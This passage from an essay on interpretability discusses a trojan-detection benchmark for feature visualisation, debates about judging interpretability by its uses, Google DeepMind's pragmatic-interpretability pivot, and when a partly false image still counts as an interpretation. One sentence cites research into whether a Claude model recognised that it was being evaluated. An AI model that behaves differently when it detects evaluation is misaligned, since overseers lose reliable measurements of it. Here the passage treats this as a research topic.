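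The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools, giving them direct access to data that contained the trigger. These conditions were generous, because an attribution tool can only mark a trigger in an image that contains it, but the tools still often failed to identify the trojans. The researchers then evaluated seven feature-synthesis methods on the benchmark.

This is a fairer test of what feature visualisation is supposed to be good at than the two-photograph task. Photographs did better in that task, but the test photographs resembled the reference photographs. Photographs have no such advantage when the collection lacks the important trigger. They could therefore be the better guide to a unit's everyday responses, while synthetic images are the better way to look for a hidden fault.

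The benchmark has its own limits. It deliberately uses triggers that people can recognise, so success wouldn't show that a tool works for faults that no familiar concept describes. A planted fault may also be stronger than one that arises by accident in training. And someone who knows that a network contains a trojan has a reason to investigate oddities that an ordinary user might dismiss as noise.

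An image can be useful in this test without being accurate in every respect. An image of smeared blue shapes with three lobes would be useful if it led someone to guess clover, even if it got the stem, texture and size wrong. LIME's model of the wolf classifier was similarly right about the one cause that mattered but unreliable about much else.

### Judging interpretability by what it is for

Krishnan (2020) holds roughly that if usefulness is what matters, the question of what counts as an interpretation may be a distraction. People want interpretability for other ends, and on this view it should be judged by how well it serves them. As Erasmus and colleagues report the argument, pursuing definitions encourages people to treat every problem caused by an opaque network as a lack of transparency, when other solutions may exist. Krishnan would probably ask what someone needs a feature visualisation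 for and whether something else would serve better, rather than whether it is an interpretation.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies a similar idea to medicine. Grote argues that opacity matters there to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it came from, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. One alternative to interpretation is to use evidence that the system is reliable. Knoks and Raleigh explain that Durán and Jongsma would accept a medical system's results based on verification, robustness tests, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

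Knoks and Raleigh agree that a good record is sometimes enough. They find a good record more convincing for standardised scans of a single organ than for a system whose inputs vary widely, because past success is a weaker guide to unfamiliar inputs. Páez similarly objects that accuracy on old data doesn't show whether a model has learned a pattern that will hold in future. The wolf classifier, for example, could have had an excellent record before anyone tested it on a photo of a husky in the snow. Erasmus and colleagues accept that there may be solutions to opacity other than interpretation, but deny that this makes a definition of interpretability pointless. People who do try to interpret a network still need to know when they have succeeded.

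Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* goes further and suggests that a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. This is surely true of some uses. Someone choosing between two films, for example, doesn't need the real reason for a recommendation.

The same shift towards purposes has taken place within mechanistic interpretability. In late 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for the real goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda that year, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", because the obstacles to deeply and reliably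 understanding what AI systems are thinking had come to look too great.

The team recommends starting with the simplest methods that might solve the task, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised that it was being evaluated. In that research, a simple form of steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity while it runs, worked better than complex methods.

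By this standard, a researcher who wants to know how a unit responds to ordinary photographs should start with photographs. A researcher looking for an unknown trigger has a better reason to use feature visualisation, and can compare it with simpler methods by using planted trojans as a proxy task.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging success by a chosen downstream metric and calls the pragmatic pitch "quietly broken". It accepts that the approach is appealing, especially when people expect powerful AI soon. The older hope was that understanding networks would eventually prove useful in ways nobody could specify in advance, which is hard to defend under pressure.

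Concern about such metrics is reasonable, because a score can rise without any gain in understanding. Suppose an image prior tends to produce bright, compact patches, and most of the planted triggers look like that too. People would find more trojans with these images, even if the images reflected little about the network. As a control, researchers could show people images from a clean network. If people named the same triggers just as often, the higher score would have come from the prior. The objection therefore applies more to carelessly chosen tasks than to the use of tasks in general.

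A comment on the forum post *EIS II* raises another objection, using an analogy with early electric cars. They were worse than petrol cars in every respect except theoretical promise, and people judged them separately. Anyone comparing the two only on current performance would have had no reason to keep working on electric cars. The analogy gives some support to circuit research, which is young and resource-intensive, but less to feature visualisation, whose basic search method has changed little since 2009.

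Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't reveal how the trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this wider understanding. A series of separate proxy tasks could also fail to provide it, and so could a collection of feature visualisations, however good, since each visualisation concerns a single unit.

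The two sides differ less than the word "pivot" suggests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team still allows projects that begin from curiosity, provided that researchers limit the time they spend exploring and later validate their findings on a proxy task. The team rejects exploration that nobody has to check. A critic could reasonably reply that some discoveries become useful only after years, and that a short time limit would have ruled them out. The study of curve detectors took months and mainly produced knowledge of ten neurons.

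### An interpretation of what?

If an interpretation had to be completely true, only the full list of weights would qualify, and nobody can understand that. Usefulness alone is too weak a requirement. The arbitrary highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment improved users' decisions, but it would be odd to call them an interpretation of the model.

A better requirement is that an interpretation should be right about the relationship its user relies on, for the inputs the user cares about. It can be false in other respects. This is close to Elgin's idea of "true enough", but the requirement means that we can't tell whether a useful image is an interpretation without saying what it is supposed to interpret.

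The unit with weights $(1, 0)$ responds to birds and ignores branches, but its image, $(1,\, 0.8)$, contains both. "Branches activate this unit" is a false causal claim, because adding a branch to a picture does not change the unit's activation. But the correlation between birds and branches is 0.8, so in natural photographs the amount of branch accounts for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variation in activation. Someone sorting ordinary photographs could therefore make good use of the image. As an interpretation, it is a fair guide to which photographs tend to activate the unit, but it is misleading about what in those photographs causes the activation.

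The image of dumbbells with arms attached is a different case. It misrepresents dumbbells, but if Mordvintsev and colleagues were right about the training photographs, it accurately shows what the network learned, and the arms are the most informative part. A prior that removed the arms to make the dumbbells look more accurate would have hidden the network's fault.

Some uses of an interpretation require more truth than others. Fleisher points out that a person who is refused a loan may have a right to the reason, and that telling them their income was too low respects this right only if income drove the decision. An image or sentence that led the applicant to improve their finances, and so to succeed next time, would be useful even if the bank's system had ignored income, but it wouldn't have told them why they were refused.

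The first image of unit 143 was useful because it prompted the tests that led Olah and colleagues to the description "fur", even though the image was not a good interpretation of the unit. The better description is due mostly to those tests, which could have shown that "fur" was wrong too.
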